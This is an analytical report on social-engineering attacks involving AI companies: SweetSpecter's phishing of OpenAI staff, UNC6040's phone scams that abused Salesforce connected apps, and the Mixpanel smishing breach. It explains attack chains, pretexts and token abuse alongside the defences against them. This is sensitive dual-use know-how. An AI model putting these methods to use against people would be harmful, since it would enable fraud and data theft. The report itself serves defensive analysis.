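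Hackers were still hijacking X accounts in October 2026, when they used Microsoft's account to promote a scheme themed on Clippy, the company's old cartoon assistant, according to *Microsoft’s X Account Hijacked in Clippy Crypto Scheme* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

### Accounts outside the employer's control

These attackers seem to have wanted OpenAI's name and its employees' followers, and to have had no interest in how its models work. They advertised a token from the account of Pachocki, the chief scientist, which a spy would have been very unlikely to do because it revealed the takeover. A spy could have read his private messages and written to colleagues under his name, perhaps for months. None of the published reports mentions this, but the takeovers show that it was possible.

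OpenAI could have done little to prevent the hijacking of its employees' personal X accounts. An employer can require passkeys for work accounts, watch for odd logins and end a suspicious session within minutes. It can't do any of this for a personal X account, where the employee chooses the settings and X holds the logs. Employers have the same problem with personal email, and the phishing emails that OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 went to staff's personal addresses as well as their work ones. OpenAI had more control over the Newsroom account, because it could decide who had access and how they logged in.

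For personal accounts, the remaining protection is advice like that in the memo. Monahan recommends a guide with steps for turning on MFA, checking who has delegate access, and removing phone numbers from X. Removing the number makes a SIM swap much less useful. She suggests that even people who have already followed the guide go through it again, because X has changed some settings over time and encouraged users to add their phone numbers back.

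## The 2024 SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, attackers emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, pretending to be a ChatGPT user who needed help. The emails had an attachment that would have let the attackers control the recipient's computer. More is publicly known about this attempt than about any other on an AI company's staff, because both OpenAI and a security firm described it.

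Proofpoint's *Security Brief* of May 16, 2024 described the emails without naming the company they targeted. OpenAI identified itself as the target on October 9 in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), a report on the misuse of its models. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same emails, since the month, the malware and the name of the attachment all match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its image of the email.

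Proofpoint calls the senders UNK_SweetSpecter, and OpenAI calls them SweetSpecter. "UNK" marks a cluster of activity that Proofpoint has not yet seen enough of to assign a number, as it did for TA419, the group that posed as an Anthropic employee in 2026.

### A ChatGPT user with a problem

The attackers used a free email account. According to Axios, they posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool used for work. According to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024), they asked the recipient to answer the questions in an attached document or forward them to the right technical staff.

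A support request is a good pretext for approaching people at OpenAI. ChatGPT has so many users that a complaint from a stranger is unremarkable. A free email address would look odd on a message from a bank or a supplier, but not on one from an ordinary user. People who report a fault often attach a screenshot or a list of error messages, so the attachment had an innocent explanation too. Employees who helped build the product may also want to know what went wrong.

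Asking recipients to forward the questions was probably the cleverest part. A recipient who couldn't answer them might have forwarded the email to an engineer. The attackers would then have reached that engineer through a colleague, without having to find out the engineer's name.

The pretext also had weaknesses. An employee could have referred the sender to customer support without opening anything. A support request sent to a personal email address should have looked even stranger, because a customer has no obvious reason to write there.

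The attackers probably found the email addresses easily. In the handful of campaigns that Proofpoint had seen use the same malware, almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be public.

It is less clear exactly who received the emails. OpenAI mentions only its employees. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten recipients, but it could count only the emails it saw. It said they all had "a direct connection" to one leading US AI organisation, which could include people who weren't employees, and the opening sentence of its report mentions targets in universities and government as well as industry. Some recipients may have been outsiders who worked with OpenAI, or that sentence may also cover other emails.

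### From the attachment to the trojan

The attachment was a zip archive called "some problems.zip" that contained a Windows shortcut, a file that normally opens a program or document but can also carry commands. Windows hides a shortcut's file extension, so it can look like a document.

According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), opening the attachment would have displayed a Word document listing error and service messages from ChatGPT. In the background, a script would have unpacked and started SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan. Seeing the promised list of errors would probably have kept recipients from becoming suspicious and calling the security team, as they might have if nothing had appeared.

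The research team Cisco Talos first described SugarGh0st in November 2023. It found that the program could record keystrokes, take screenshots, use the webcam, copy files and erase the computer's event logs, capabilities against which a passkey offers little protection.

The attack had to get through five steps, and a different control could act at each:

| Step | What the attackers needed | What could stop them |
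|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The email reaches an inbox with its attachment | A filter that looks inside zip files and rejects shortcuts or known malware |
| Opening | The recipient opens the archive and then the shortcut | The recipient's suspicion, or a computer that doesn't run Windows |
| Installation | Windows runs the script, which starts the trojan | Settings that block such scripts, or security software that recognises the files |
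| Contact | The trojan reaches the attackers' server | A block on the server's address, or monitoring that notices the connection |
| Theft | The attackers copy what the employee can open | Limits on access, or an alert about unusual copying |

According to OpenAI, the emails to work addresses were not delivered. Defenders would also have had a fair chance of detecting the later steps, because the attackers reused so much. Proofpoint found that their shortcut was nearly identical to ones from Talos' research, including the false timestamps. The attackers had moved to a new server and replaced the letter O with a zero in the name of the entry that restarts the trojan, but the trojan still identified itself to its server in the same way. In the sample that Talos studied, it tried to connect every ten seconds, a regular pattern that network monitoring can detect.

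The campaign stood out for its narrow targeting. Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the method technically sophisticated. Old tools make sense for a first approach because an attacker loses little if a filter catches them, and widely available code gives investigators fewer clues.

### How strong the link to China is

When Talos first described SugarGh0st, it had only low confidence that the operators spoke Chinese. Two of the decoy documents it found listed a last editor whose name was in Simplified Chinese. The trojan was a modified version of Gh0st RAT, which was popular with Chinese-speaking hackers, but a Chinese group had released the source code in 2008, so anyone could have adapted it. One target was Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, which would interest Chinese intelligence and presumably several other countries' services.

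Proofpoint found the same traces of Chinese in earlier SugarGh0st campaigns, but wrote that it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It had evidence connecting the May emails to those campaigns, however. The similar shortcut is weak evidence, because Talos' samples were public and someone else could have copied them. The server is better evidence, because its domain had briefly shared an internet address with a domain from the earlier attacks, which is harder for an imitator to arrange.

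OpenAI made a stronger claim but published less evidence. It described SweetSpecter as "a suspected China-based adversary", based on an assessment from a source it called credible but did not name. It may have known more than it published, because by October it had examined ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the group. Account records can include sign-up details and hours of use, but OpenAI published neither.

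There is reasonable public evidence that SweetSpecter's members speak Chinese, but outsiders have little more than OpenAI's own statement to show that they work from China. The claim that they work for the Chinese state rests mostly on their choice of targets, and neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI asserts it outright. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, writes that the disclosure revived concerns about "bad actors in Beijing", which goes further than the evidence. Fiegerman also reports that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks, though that general denial does not address these emails.

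### What the attackers wanted

OpenAI did not suggest a motive for the attack. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, because they targeted a small number of experts, referred to a particular AI tool and asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel".

The last two points are weaker evidence than they seem. Any invented complaint about ChatGPT has to mention ChatGPT, and a real customer with a technical fault might well ask for a technical person. The choice of recipients is stronger evidence, because a thief after customer records would have done better to write to the support or sales teams. SugarGh0st's other targets, which included a South Asian government organisation, a US telecommunications company and an international media organisation, also fit espionage better than crime. Proofpoint's guess is therefore a good one, although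 the evidence doesn't show whether the attackers wanted research methods, internal discussions or just a foothold to look around.

Proofpoint also suggested a reason for the timing. On May 8, Reuters reported that the US government was considering limits on China's access to advanced AI models. The Daily Mirror's reprint, *U.S. eyes curbs on China’s access to AI software*, describes a possible ban on exporting models whose makers keep their workings secret. Proofpoint reasoned that if Chinese organisations could not obtain the technology, hackers aligned with China might target people who had access to it.

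This may be true of the long dispute over AI exports, but the Reuters story is unlikely to have prompted the emails. Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on May 8, the day the story appeared. The attackers could have written the email that quickly, but Talos found that the server's domain dated from March. The trojan had the internal version number 2024.2. Unit 42's *Operation Diplomatic Specter* reports that SugarGh0st campaign labels consist of a year and a month. If the version number follows the same pattern, the attackers prepared this copy for use in February. They may originally have meant the server and the trojan for other targets.

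### The tip and the filter

According to OpenAI, a "credible source" told the company in May 2024 that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter sending malicious attachments to the corporate and personal addresses of some OpenAI employees. OpenAI's security staff contacted the employees they believed the attackers had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails from reaching corporate accounts.

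If that account is right, the filter blocked the emails before anyone at OpenAI knew what they were. Filters at a large company block more malicious mail than staff can study. OpenAI doesn't specify which control blocked these emails. It could have been a general rule against shortcuts in zip files, which would have blocked them without distinguishing espionage from other malicious mail.

A company that recognises a blocked email as part of a campaign can warn the targets, search for other messages and watch for attempts by other routes. OpenAI seems to have been able to do this only because of the tip. Without it, an attacker whose email had failed could have tried again by text message or through a contractor, and nobody at OpenAI would have been on the alert.

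Proofpoint, which supplied the pictures, is the obvious candidate for the source. Another possibility is Yahoo. Proofpoint thanked Yahoo's security team, the Paranoids, for helping with the investigation, and Yahoo's free email service might have let it see messages that a company's own filter never handles. This is a guess, since Proofpoint doesn't name the provider of the attackers' account or say what Yahoo contributed.

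Employees never received the emails sent to their work addresses, so the outcome there doesn't reflect their judgement or prove that the company's training works. Nobody knows how many would have opened the attachment, and they might have done so if the attackers had found a file type that the filter let through.

### The personal addresses

OpenAI's account is much less clear about the emails to personal addresses. The tip covered both personal and corporate accounts, but the finding about existing controls covers only corporate email. The company makes broader claims elsewhere. It describes the attempts on both kinds of address as unsuccessful in the summary of its October report, and it ends the case study by saying that its security mechanisms blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes".

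That last statement probably refers to work accounts alone, since OpenAI's filter would not normally handle private email.

The attempts on personal addresses may still have failed, as OpenAI says. The email providers could have caught the messages, or the recipients could have ignored them or opened them on a phone, where the shortcut would do nothing. OpenAI's security staff spoke to the targeted employees and may have inspected their computers. But the company published no details of this, and an employee who opened the attachment and saw a list of error messages might have sincerely reported that nothing happened.

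If any employee resisted the attack through good judgement, they probably did so in a private inbox. OpenAI does not mention an employee reporting one of these emails. Perhaps nobody saw one, or someone deleted it without reporting it. Many people would not think to tell their employer about an odd message in their private email.

Any infected computer would have had to look up the address of the attackers' server. Talos saw such lookups until April 21, before the known emails to OpenAI, and reported none after that. The April lookups might have come from earlier victims or from the attackers' own tests. The lack of later ones is only slight evidence that the emails infected no one, because Talos' records cover only networks that use a Cisco service, and an employee's home computer probably wouldn't be on one.

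OpenAI's monitoring would not have covered a trojan on an employee's home computer. How much the trojan could steal would depend on whether the employee also used that computer for work.

### What the group asked ChatGPT

While examining the campaign's servers, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that were using the same infrastructure, and banned them. Using ChatGPT was a careless mistake by the attackers, because OpenAI could read their conversations. OpenAI has not published how many accounts there were or when they were active.

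OpenAI lists a dozen kinds of request, most of them about breaking into computers by technical means. The users asked about flaws in various applications and how to find systems still exposed to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. They also asked how to build tools that scan the whole internet, and looked for ways into a prominent car manufacturer's systems. Two requests involved code for sending text messages automatically, in one case to numbers the attackers specified. Such code could be used for phishing by text message, but OpenAI does not say that it was.

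Two others are plainly about deceiving people. The users asked which themes would interest government department employees and which attachment names would avoid being blocked. They also asked for variations on a job recruitment message they supplied. With several versions, an attacker can write to many people without sending identical text, which a filter or two colleagues comparing emails would be more likely to catch.

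None of the listed requests concerns OpenAI's staff or a complaint about ChatGPT. The accounts show that the group used ChatGPT for social engineering, but there is no public evidence that it used ChatGPT to write the emails to OpenAI. The request about government employees fits the group's usual targets better. OpenAI does not say who the recruitment message was for.

OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to give the group any capability it couldn't have got from public sources. This is believable for the listed requests. Log4Shell was well documented and more than two years old by then, and a competent hacker could have found most of the answers with a search engine. But OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion. It chose the examples, and it did not publish the answers or indicate which requests the model refused.

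"No novel capability" is also a narrow test. A group whose members write poor English benefits from a tool that rewrites a recruitment message ten ways in a minute, even though a human translator could have done the same. The tool also lets the group approach more people with the same effort.

The conclusion applies to the models of 2024 and can't be extended to later ones, though OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes attackers as adding AI to familiar methods.

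### Why it took several companies

No single company could have gathered all the evidence in this case. Talos had published a description of the malware and how it installed itself, so other researchers could recognise both. Proofpoint saw some of the emails and connected them to earlier attacks. Only OpenAI, which began investigating because someone told it to, could check which emails had reached its employees or find the ChatGPT accounts.

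OpenAI used such cases in its October report to argue that AI companies may see attackers writing messages or fixing code, after email and internet providers see them setting up and before social networks see what they publish. In August 2024, for example, Microsoft exposed websites that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to identify related ChatGPT accounts, whose owners were also posting from an Instagram account. OpenAI passed this on, and Meta connected the Instagram account to an Iranian campaign from 2021 that nobody had publicly linked to the websites.

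A later phishing case involved a closer link than the one to SweetSpecter. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Several customers can rent space on the same server, but they are much less likely to share an email address.

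The private tip let OpenAI warn the people at risk. Eight days after first seeing the files, Proofpoint published their digital fingerprints and the server's address so that every other organisation could block both. This also alerted the attackers that they had been caught. OpenAI published its account much later, when it was little help in blocking the same emails, but it confirmed to other AI companies that one of them had been a target. Proofpoint had not named the "organization", so they could not have been sure of this earlier unless someone had warned them privately.

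### The group since 2024

In June 2024, Talos gave the name SneakyChef to a group it had been watching use SugarGh0st. Talos now had medium confidence that the operators spoke Chinese, partly because of the language in a newly found sample. The group had kept using one of its old domains for months after Talos exposed it. Its decoys were mostly scanned government documents, many of them about foreign ministries or embassies, including those of Angola, India, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

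Talos inferred the targets from the decoys and had low confidence in the list. Antoniuk's *Spies with upgraded Gh0st RAT appear to be new operation, researchers say* omits that caution and describes ministries and embassies in at least nine countries as infected. Talos mentioned Proofpoint's findings as a sign that the use of SugarGh0st was spreading to new kinds of targets. It did not directly say that SneakyChef had sent the emails to the AI experts, although it listed the server from that campaign among the group's domains.

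The names are confusing, and the confusion affects how strong the evidence looks:

| Name | Who uses it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| UNK_SweetSpecter | Proofpoint | The group that sent the May 2024 emails |
| SweetSpecter | OpenAI | The same group |
| SweetSpecter | Unit 42 | A malicious program that resembles SugarGh0st |
| SneakyChef | Cisco Talos | A group that uses SugarGh0st |
| Phantom Taurus | Unit 42 | A group that uses the SweetSpecter program |

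In May 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a long campaign against governments. It assessed with high confidence that a single group was behind the campaign, working for Chinese state-aligned interests. OpenAI appears to have treated this group as the sender of the emails to its staff. It links to Unit 42's report and writes that SweetSpecter had previously focused on "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia", a phrase that also appears in that report. An article on Vulners likewise treats SneakyChef and Unit 42's group as the same.

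Unit 42 does not claim that the group it described is the one that emailed OpenAI staff. It named its program SweetSpecter because the program shared some code and settings with SugarGh0st. The group it described mostly got in through known flaws in mail and web servers, which did not require fooling an employee. Shared code alone does not show that the two are one group, so Unit 42's high confidence about its own group should not be applied to the people who wrote to OpenAI unless someone publishes a firmer connection.

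In September 2025, after observing the group for more than two years, Unit 42 renamed it Phantom Taurus. Unit 42 reported that the group had moved from stealing emails to searching databases directly, and that it targeted governments and telecommunications organisations. Unit 42 did not mention any AI companies.

Little else has come out about the people behind the 2024 emails. As of August 2025, the newest reference in the *SneakyChef* entry on Malpedia, a research catalogue of malware and hacking groups, was the Talos report of June 2024. No later SweetSpecter attempt on OpenAI appears to be public. The group may have lost interest, or it may have changed its tools and servers, in which case researchers could be tracking it under yet another name.

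## Telephone deception and Google's customer database, 2025

In June 2025, thieves copied the contact details of small and medium-sized businesses from a database that Google kept on Salesforce, a service where companies store their customer records. Google linked the theft to a group whose members phone employees and pretend to be from IT support. The group's main method did not require employees to reveal their passwords.

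Google's security researchers already tracked the group as UNC6040. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025), published on June 4, describes the group's calls to other companies. Two months later, Google disclosed its own loss in a paragraph it added to the top of that post.

Murphy (2025), in *Google warns hackers stealing Salesforce data from companies*, reports that the callers had broken into at least 20 companies in the US and Europe by June 4. They wanted money, but some victims did not receive a demand until months after the theft. The demands were typically for payment in bitcoin within 72 hours.

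### How the calls worked

The calls began in October 2024, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). The attackers commonly phoned a company's call centre, said they were fixing a company-wide connectivity problem, and asked the employee who answered to help close an automatically generated ticket. Call centre staff deal with tickets all day, so the request would have seemed routine.

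The next part of the attack used a normal feature of Salesforce. Companies can link other programs, known as connected apps, to their customer records. One of these is Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for moving large amounts of data in and out. The attackers used Data Loader, often in a modified version, as follows:

1. The attacker starts the app on their own computer and obtains a short connection code for it.
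2. The attacker directs the employee to Salesforce's real page for connecting an app, where the employee logs in as usual.
3. The employee types in the code and approves the connection.
4. Salesforce gives the attacker's app a token, a digital pass that lets it request data without logging in.
5. The app copies whatever records the employee's permissions allow.

A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the site is genuine and the right person is logging in. Changing the password afterwards doesn't help either, because the token can keep working. The FBI adds that the app's activity can look like a trusted program's, since Salesforce itself issued the token. Some attackers named their app "My Ticket Portal" to match the story they told on the phone.

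The callers also used more ordinary phishing, sending some employees to a fake login page for Okta, a service that manages staff logins, and asking others directly for passwords and MFA codes. They used stolen logins to move from Salesforce into victims' Okta and Microsoft 365 accounts.

Google and Salesforce agree that the attackers exploited no flaw in Salesforce's software. A Salesforce spokesperson told Bloomberg that such scams exploit gaps in "individual users' cybersecurity awareness". That puts too much of the blame on the employees, because Salesforce had let many of them connect apps that their company had never installed. In early September 2025, Salesforce stopped most users from connecting uninstalled apps, as its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains. People who had already approved one could keep using it, unless it relied on the kind of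 connection code that the callers had exploited.

### Whether anyone at Google took a call

Google wrote that "similar UNC6040 activity" had affected one of its corporate Salesforce systems in June, but it has not said whether the attackers called its staff. It did not describe a pretext or say whether anyone had approved an app.

"Similar" activity probably means a phone call. In the June post, Google's researchers wrote that the attackers had manipulated people in every case the researchers had observed. ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025) repeated this word for word in *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* on September 30, by which time those cases should have included Google's own. Because the wording is identical, they may have copied the old sentence without considering whether it covered Google. If there was a call, the person who took it could have worked for an outside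 firm that handled sales for Google.

Deception is therefore well established for the campaign as a whole but only suspected at Google, though on much stronger grounds than for the hijacked X accounts.

News coverage was less cautious than Google's post. Axios' *Google says hackers breached one of its databases* (2025) treats the incident as proof that even Google is vulnerable to social engineering. It also reports that Google named ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, as the culprit, and Cyber Daily describes UNC6040 as "better known as ShinyHunters". Google's post attributes the thefts to UNC6040 and tracks the later demands for money under a separate label, UNC6240. The people making those demands say they are ShinyHunters, but Google's researchers thought this claim was probably meant to frighten victims. Because some demands came long after the thefts, the researchers thought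 a second group might be making money from the stolen data.

### When Google knew and whom it told

Google has published three of the relevant dates, but not the day of the theft or the day it noticed:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June, day unknown | Attackers get into Google's Salesforce system |
| June 4 | Google publishes its research on UNC6040 |
| August 5 | Google discloses its own loss |
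| August 8 | Google finishes emailing those affected |

The affected businesses waited between 39 and 68 days for an email from Google, depending on when in June the theft happened. Google needed some time to work out what the thieves had copied, but it should not have had difficulty finding addresses, because the database consisted largely of contact details.

It is also unclear whether the theft came before or after the June 4 post. If it came after, the attackers succeeded against Google with a method its own researchers had just publicly explained. If it came before, the researchers may have known about it when they wrote the post.

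Google wrote that the attackers had access for "a small window of time before the access was cut off". This implies that someone noticed fairly quickly, but Google did not say who noticed, who ended the access or how long it lasted.

### What the thieves took

Google described the stolen data as "basic and largely publicly available business information", such as names and contact details. Paganini (2025) reports in *Google confirms Salesforce CRM breach, faces extortion threat* that the database held records of potential Google Ads customers. The thieves got no financial data and nothing from customers' advertising accounts.

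The attackers also got some notes, the part of the data least likely to have been public. BetaNews' *Salesforce attack exposed Google Ads customer data* quotes Google's notice to the businesses, which mentions "related notes" as well as contact information. Paganini says these notes were for a Google sales agent to use when contacting the business again. A criminal who had read them could pose as that agent quite convincingly.

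The thieves could still have taken a lot of data in the short window. ElAhdan and colleagues advise companies to look for large exports within ten minutes of an app's approval, because UNC6040 usually starts copying right away. The attackers claimed to have taken about 2.55 million records from Google, which has not published a figure. Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* found that the group's public claims have repeatedly exceeded what its victims later confirmed, so the true number may well be lower.

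The ransom demand is equally uncertain. Paganini reports that the attackers allegedly asked Google for 20 bitcoin, then worth about $2.3 million, and later called the demand a prank. Google's post doesn't mention a demand.

Some coverage exaggerated the theft. Trend Micro's *Google Data Breach Exposes 2.5 Billion Gmail Users to New Scam Risks* (2025) originally reported that every Gmail user could be at risk, a group roughly a thousand times larger than the number of records the attackers claimed to have. Google then denied having issued a broad warning to all Gmail users, and Trend Micro corrected its article.

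### Controls that would have helped

The most reliable protection against this trick is to limit who can approve an app. Google's researchers recommend giving that permission only to a few trusted administrators. ElAhdan and colleagues go further and advise companies to block every app that an administrator has not approved in advance. Even an employee who believed the caller could not then have done what the caller asked. The attackers could have targeted an administrator instead, but a company has fewer administrators and can train them more thoroughly.

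Calling back on a known number would also have worked if employees had done it. ElAhdan and colleagues also advise employees to ask callers for a ticket number and check it in the support system. UNC6040's callers claimed to be closing a ticket, so this check would have been hard for them to pass. But the check works only if employees become suspicious or follow the rule with every caller, including polite and helpful ones.

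Companies can also restrict exports. Most call-centre employees look up one customer at a time and have no reason to export a whole table. Data Loader needs a particular permission to work fully, and companies can withhold that permission from nearly everyone. Companies can also accept connections only from their own networks, which would have obstructed attackers who used commercial VPNs and Tor to conceal where they were connecting from.

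Monitoring has a mixed record. In one intrusion, the attacker copied the data in small portions and had taken only about 10% of it when the victim noticed and revoked access. In another, the attacker ran many small test queries, then quickly increased the volume and took entire tables. If copying starts within minutes, an automatic block on large downloads is more useful than an alert that somebody has to read. Companies often lack the necessary logs because Salesforce charges extra for most of them.

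Google hasn't published which of these controls protected its own database, so nobody outside the company can tell which one failed.

By August the callers had replaced Data Loader with their own scripts, which did much the same job. They were also registering their apps through accounts stolen from unrelated organisations instead of Salesforce trial accounts. A company checking only for suspicious copies of Data Loader would have missed the new apps, but blocking all unapproved apps would still have worked.

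### What the case shows about interest in AI

There is no sign that the attackers chose Google because it is a leading AI developer. They took advertisers' contact details, and someone looking for model weights or research methods would probably not have started with a sales database. Axios links ShinyHunters to similar thefts from the airline Qantas, the insurer Allianz Life, Louis Vuitton and Adidas. Their common link with Google was that they used Salesforce. Sekoia reached a similar conclusion about the group's history, finding that its targets each year depended on which method of access took the fewest resources to use on a large scale.

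Counting this case as an attack on an AI company is therefore correct but misleading, because it would overstate how much criminals want AI secrets. The case is still relevant to AI companies because the same call would work on their staff. At other victims, the callers went on to Microsoft 365, where an AI company might keep email and documents about its research. This apparently did not happen at Google, which said the stolen data was confined to business information. An AI company's customer records are also worth stealing, as the theft of OpenAI customers' details from its supplier Mixpanel showed later in 2025.

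People often confuse the calls with another theft that seems more closely related to AI. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens for Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, to get into Salesloft customers' Salesforce systems. The FBI tracks these attackers separately, as UNC6395, and notes that they got in by a different method. Krebs on Security (2025) lists OpenAI, Slack and Google Workspace among the hundreds of services for which the thieves had tokens. Salesloft's customers could connect their OpenAI accounts to its product, so the listing doesn't mean that anyone broke into OpenAI.

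The name ShinyHunters adds to the confusion. Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that in October Salesforce refused to pay a ransom after learning that ShinyHunters planned to release stolen data. That demand concerned the Drift theft, not the phone calls.

### The callers in 2026

Sekoia now regards ShinyHunters as a brand that several groups share, which would explain how it has survived so many arrests. Groups using the name changed their method in early 2026. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes calls aimed at the single login that opens all of an employee's work applications. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the callers said the company was updating its MFA settings and sent employees to a fake login page. They then registered their own device as the employee's second proof of identity so they could log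 in again later.

The new method may have been a response to Salesforce's restrictions on apps, though no one seems to have confirmed this. It gives an attacker access to much more than customer records. Passkeys are again a useful defense because the method depends on a fake site.

Victims faced harsher treatment too. Krebs on Security reports threats of violence against executives and their families.

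According to the security firm ZeroFox, six organisations appeared on a ShinyHunters leak site in January: Crunchbase, Panera Bread, Betterment, Edmunds, CarMax and SoundCloud. None of them is an AI developer. In August, callers deceived an employee of ReliaQuest, which sells security services. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* quotes the company as admitting to "temporarily exposing one identity". ReliaQuest published its account the day after the attack, much faster than Google had, though its name had appeared on a leak site that same day.

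In April 2026 the cloud platform Vercel confirmed an intrusion linked to the AI firm Context.ai, and a seller using the name ShinyHunters asked $2 million for what they claimed was Vercel's data. According to Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved*, ShinyHunters denied involvement and blamed impostors. Vercel traced the incident to a compromised outside service, so the case is poor evidence that the callers had begun targeting AI companies.

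By November, one group of callers had apparently stopped using the ShinyHunters name. *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that data from the group's victims, which used to appear on the ShinyHunters site, was now on a site called INCEPTION. ShinyHunters may also have returned on a new site, but *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes that claim as unverified.

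The callers behind INCEPTION still persuade people to read out codes and approve login requests, and their tools still can't get past passkeys. Since October they have used web addresses that combine the target's name with "legal" instead of ones that suggest a help desk. Researchers found more than 70 such addresses, aimed at companies in finance, healthcare, technology and other industries. A company can watch for new addresses containing its name and warn its staff, but it has to act quickly because the attackers often register them within a day of starting to call.

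## Text messages to Mixpanel staff and OpenAI's customer data, 2025

In November 2025, an attacker copied the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The attacker did not break into OpenAI itself. Mixpanel attributes the incident to smishing (phishing by text message), so there is stronger evidence of deception here than in the theft from Google's customer database five months earlier.

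Companies that use Mixpanel put its code in their website or app. The code sends Mixpanel data on clicks, logins and other actions, along with details of the user's device. OpenAI ran it on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their use of its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Most of the people in the stolen data were therefore developers, and many presumably held accounts for a business.

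### From the text messages to the public notice

Mixpanel detected the smishing campaign on November 8, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

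Mixpanel has not published the text messages, the pretext or the number of employees who fell for them. After the attack, it ended all active sessions, replaced compromised logins and reset every employee's password. These steps suggest that the attacker had stolen passwords or session cookies, though a cautious company might take the same steps after any intrusion. TechCrunch's *A data breach at analytics giant Mixpanel leaves a lot of open* reports that Mixpanel's chief executive, Jen Taylor, did not answer more than a dozen questions, including whether employees' accounts had multi-factor authentication. Passkeys would have defeated a text that led to a fake login page, but it is not publicly known whether the attacker used one.

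Mixpanel appears to have noticed the campaign itself, but the attacker still copied the data. Neither company has published the time of the export, so it is unclear whether the attacker copied the data before November 8, which would mean Mixpanel detected the attack too late, or afterwards, which would mean it was too slow to lock the attacker out.

### The 16-day wait

Neither company has explained why sixteen days passed between November 9 and the handover. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that Mixpanel had already notified OpenAI shortly after discovering the incident, although OpenAI's notice doesn't give the date of that first warning.

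There is a plausible innocent explanation for the sixteen days Mixpanel took to give OpenAI the stolen file. Mixpanel reviewed records of logins, sessions and exports across the affected accounts, and it may have needed that review to work out whose data the attacker had taken. It had thousands of customers to consider, with published figures ranging from 8,000 to more than 29,000. OpenAI's sentence about November 9 also leaves unclear whether Mixpanel knew about the export that day or found the intruder first and the export later. The delay would be harder to explain if Mixpanel already knew that day which file had been stolen.

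The delay mattered because the attacker could use the data while the people in it had no reason to be on guard. OpenAI acted within a day of receiving the dataset. It could have told all API users to expect convincing fake messages before it knew which of them were affected, because it knew what information it had been sending to Mixpanel. That would have alarmed many people unnecessarily, and whether it would have been sensible depends on how much Mixpanel had told OpenAI by then.

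Mixpanel told the public much less, and TechCrunch suggested that its announcement could set a new standard for how not to disclose a breach. Mixpanel published it just before the Thanksgiving holiday, wrote that a "limited number" of customers were affected, and did not mention that anyone had taken data, which the public learned from OpenAI.

### What the attacker took

According to OpenAI, the dataset may have included these details about each user:

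- the name on the account and its email address
- a rough location (city, state and country) based on the user's browser
- the operating system and browser
- the websites that had referred the user to OpenAI's
- the ID numbers of the user and their organisation

OpenAI said the attacker did not get chats, API requests, API usage records, passwords, payment details, government IDs or the tokens that keep users logged in. It said the attacker also did not get API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use OpenAI's models at the customer's expense. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told TechCrunch that the data also lacked the advertising identifiers from users' phones, which would have made it easier to match users with records from other apps.

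These denials deserve more trust than most because OpenAI could examine a copy of the stolen data. A denial based only on what Mixpanel was supposed to collect would have been weaker, since Mixpanel admitted in 2018 that its code had accidentally collected users' passwords. OpenAI still had to rely on Mixpanel to find and hand over everything the attacker took.

OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were affected (Jungco, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) refers to "thousands of users".

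OpenAI also had to correct its account of who was affected. On December 19 it added that the incident had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had either submitted help centre tickets or been logged in to the developer site. It called this a clarification of a notice that had mentioned only "API users", but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* quotes the first version as stating that "Users of ChatGPT and other products were not impacted". That incorrect statement stood for more than three weeks.

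The practical harm was probably small, because OpenAI says it had identified and notified the ChatGPT users at the same time as everyone else. But anyone who checked that email against OpenAI's website would have read that ChatGPT users were unaffected, and could reasonably have concluded that the email was a scam.

### Why contact details help with a second attack

Criminals can buy email addresses cheaply in bulk, but this list was more valuable because everyone on it had a known relationship with OpenAI. The senders of the fake-token scam in March 2023 had to hope that recipients cared about ChatGPT, while someone with the Mixpanel data could limit their messages to people with an account worth stealing.

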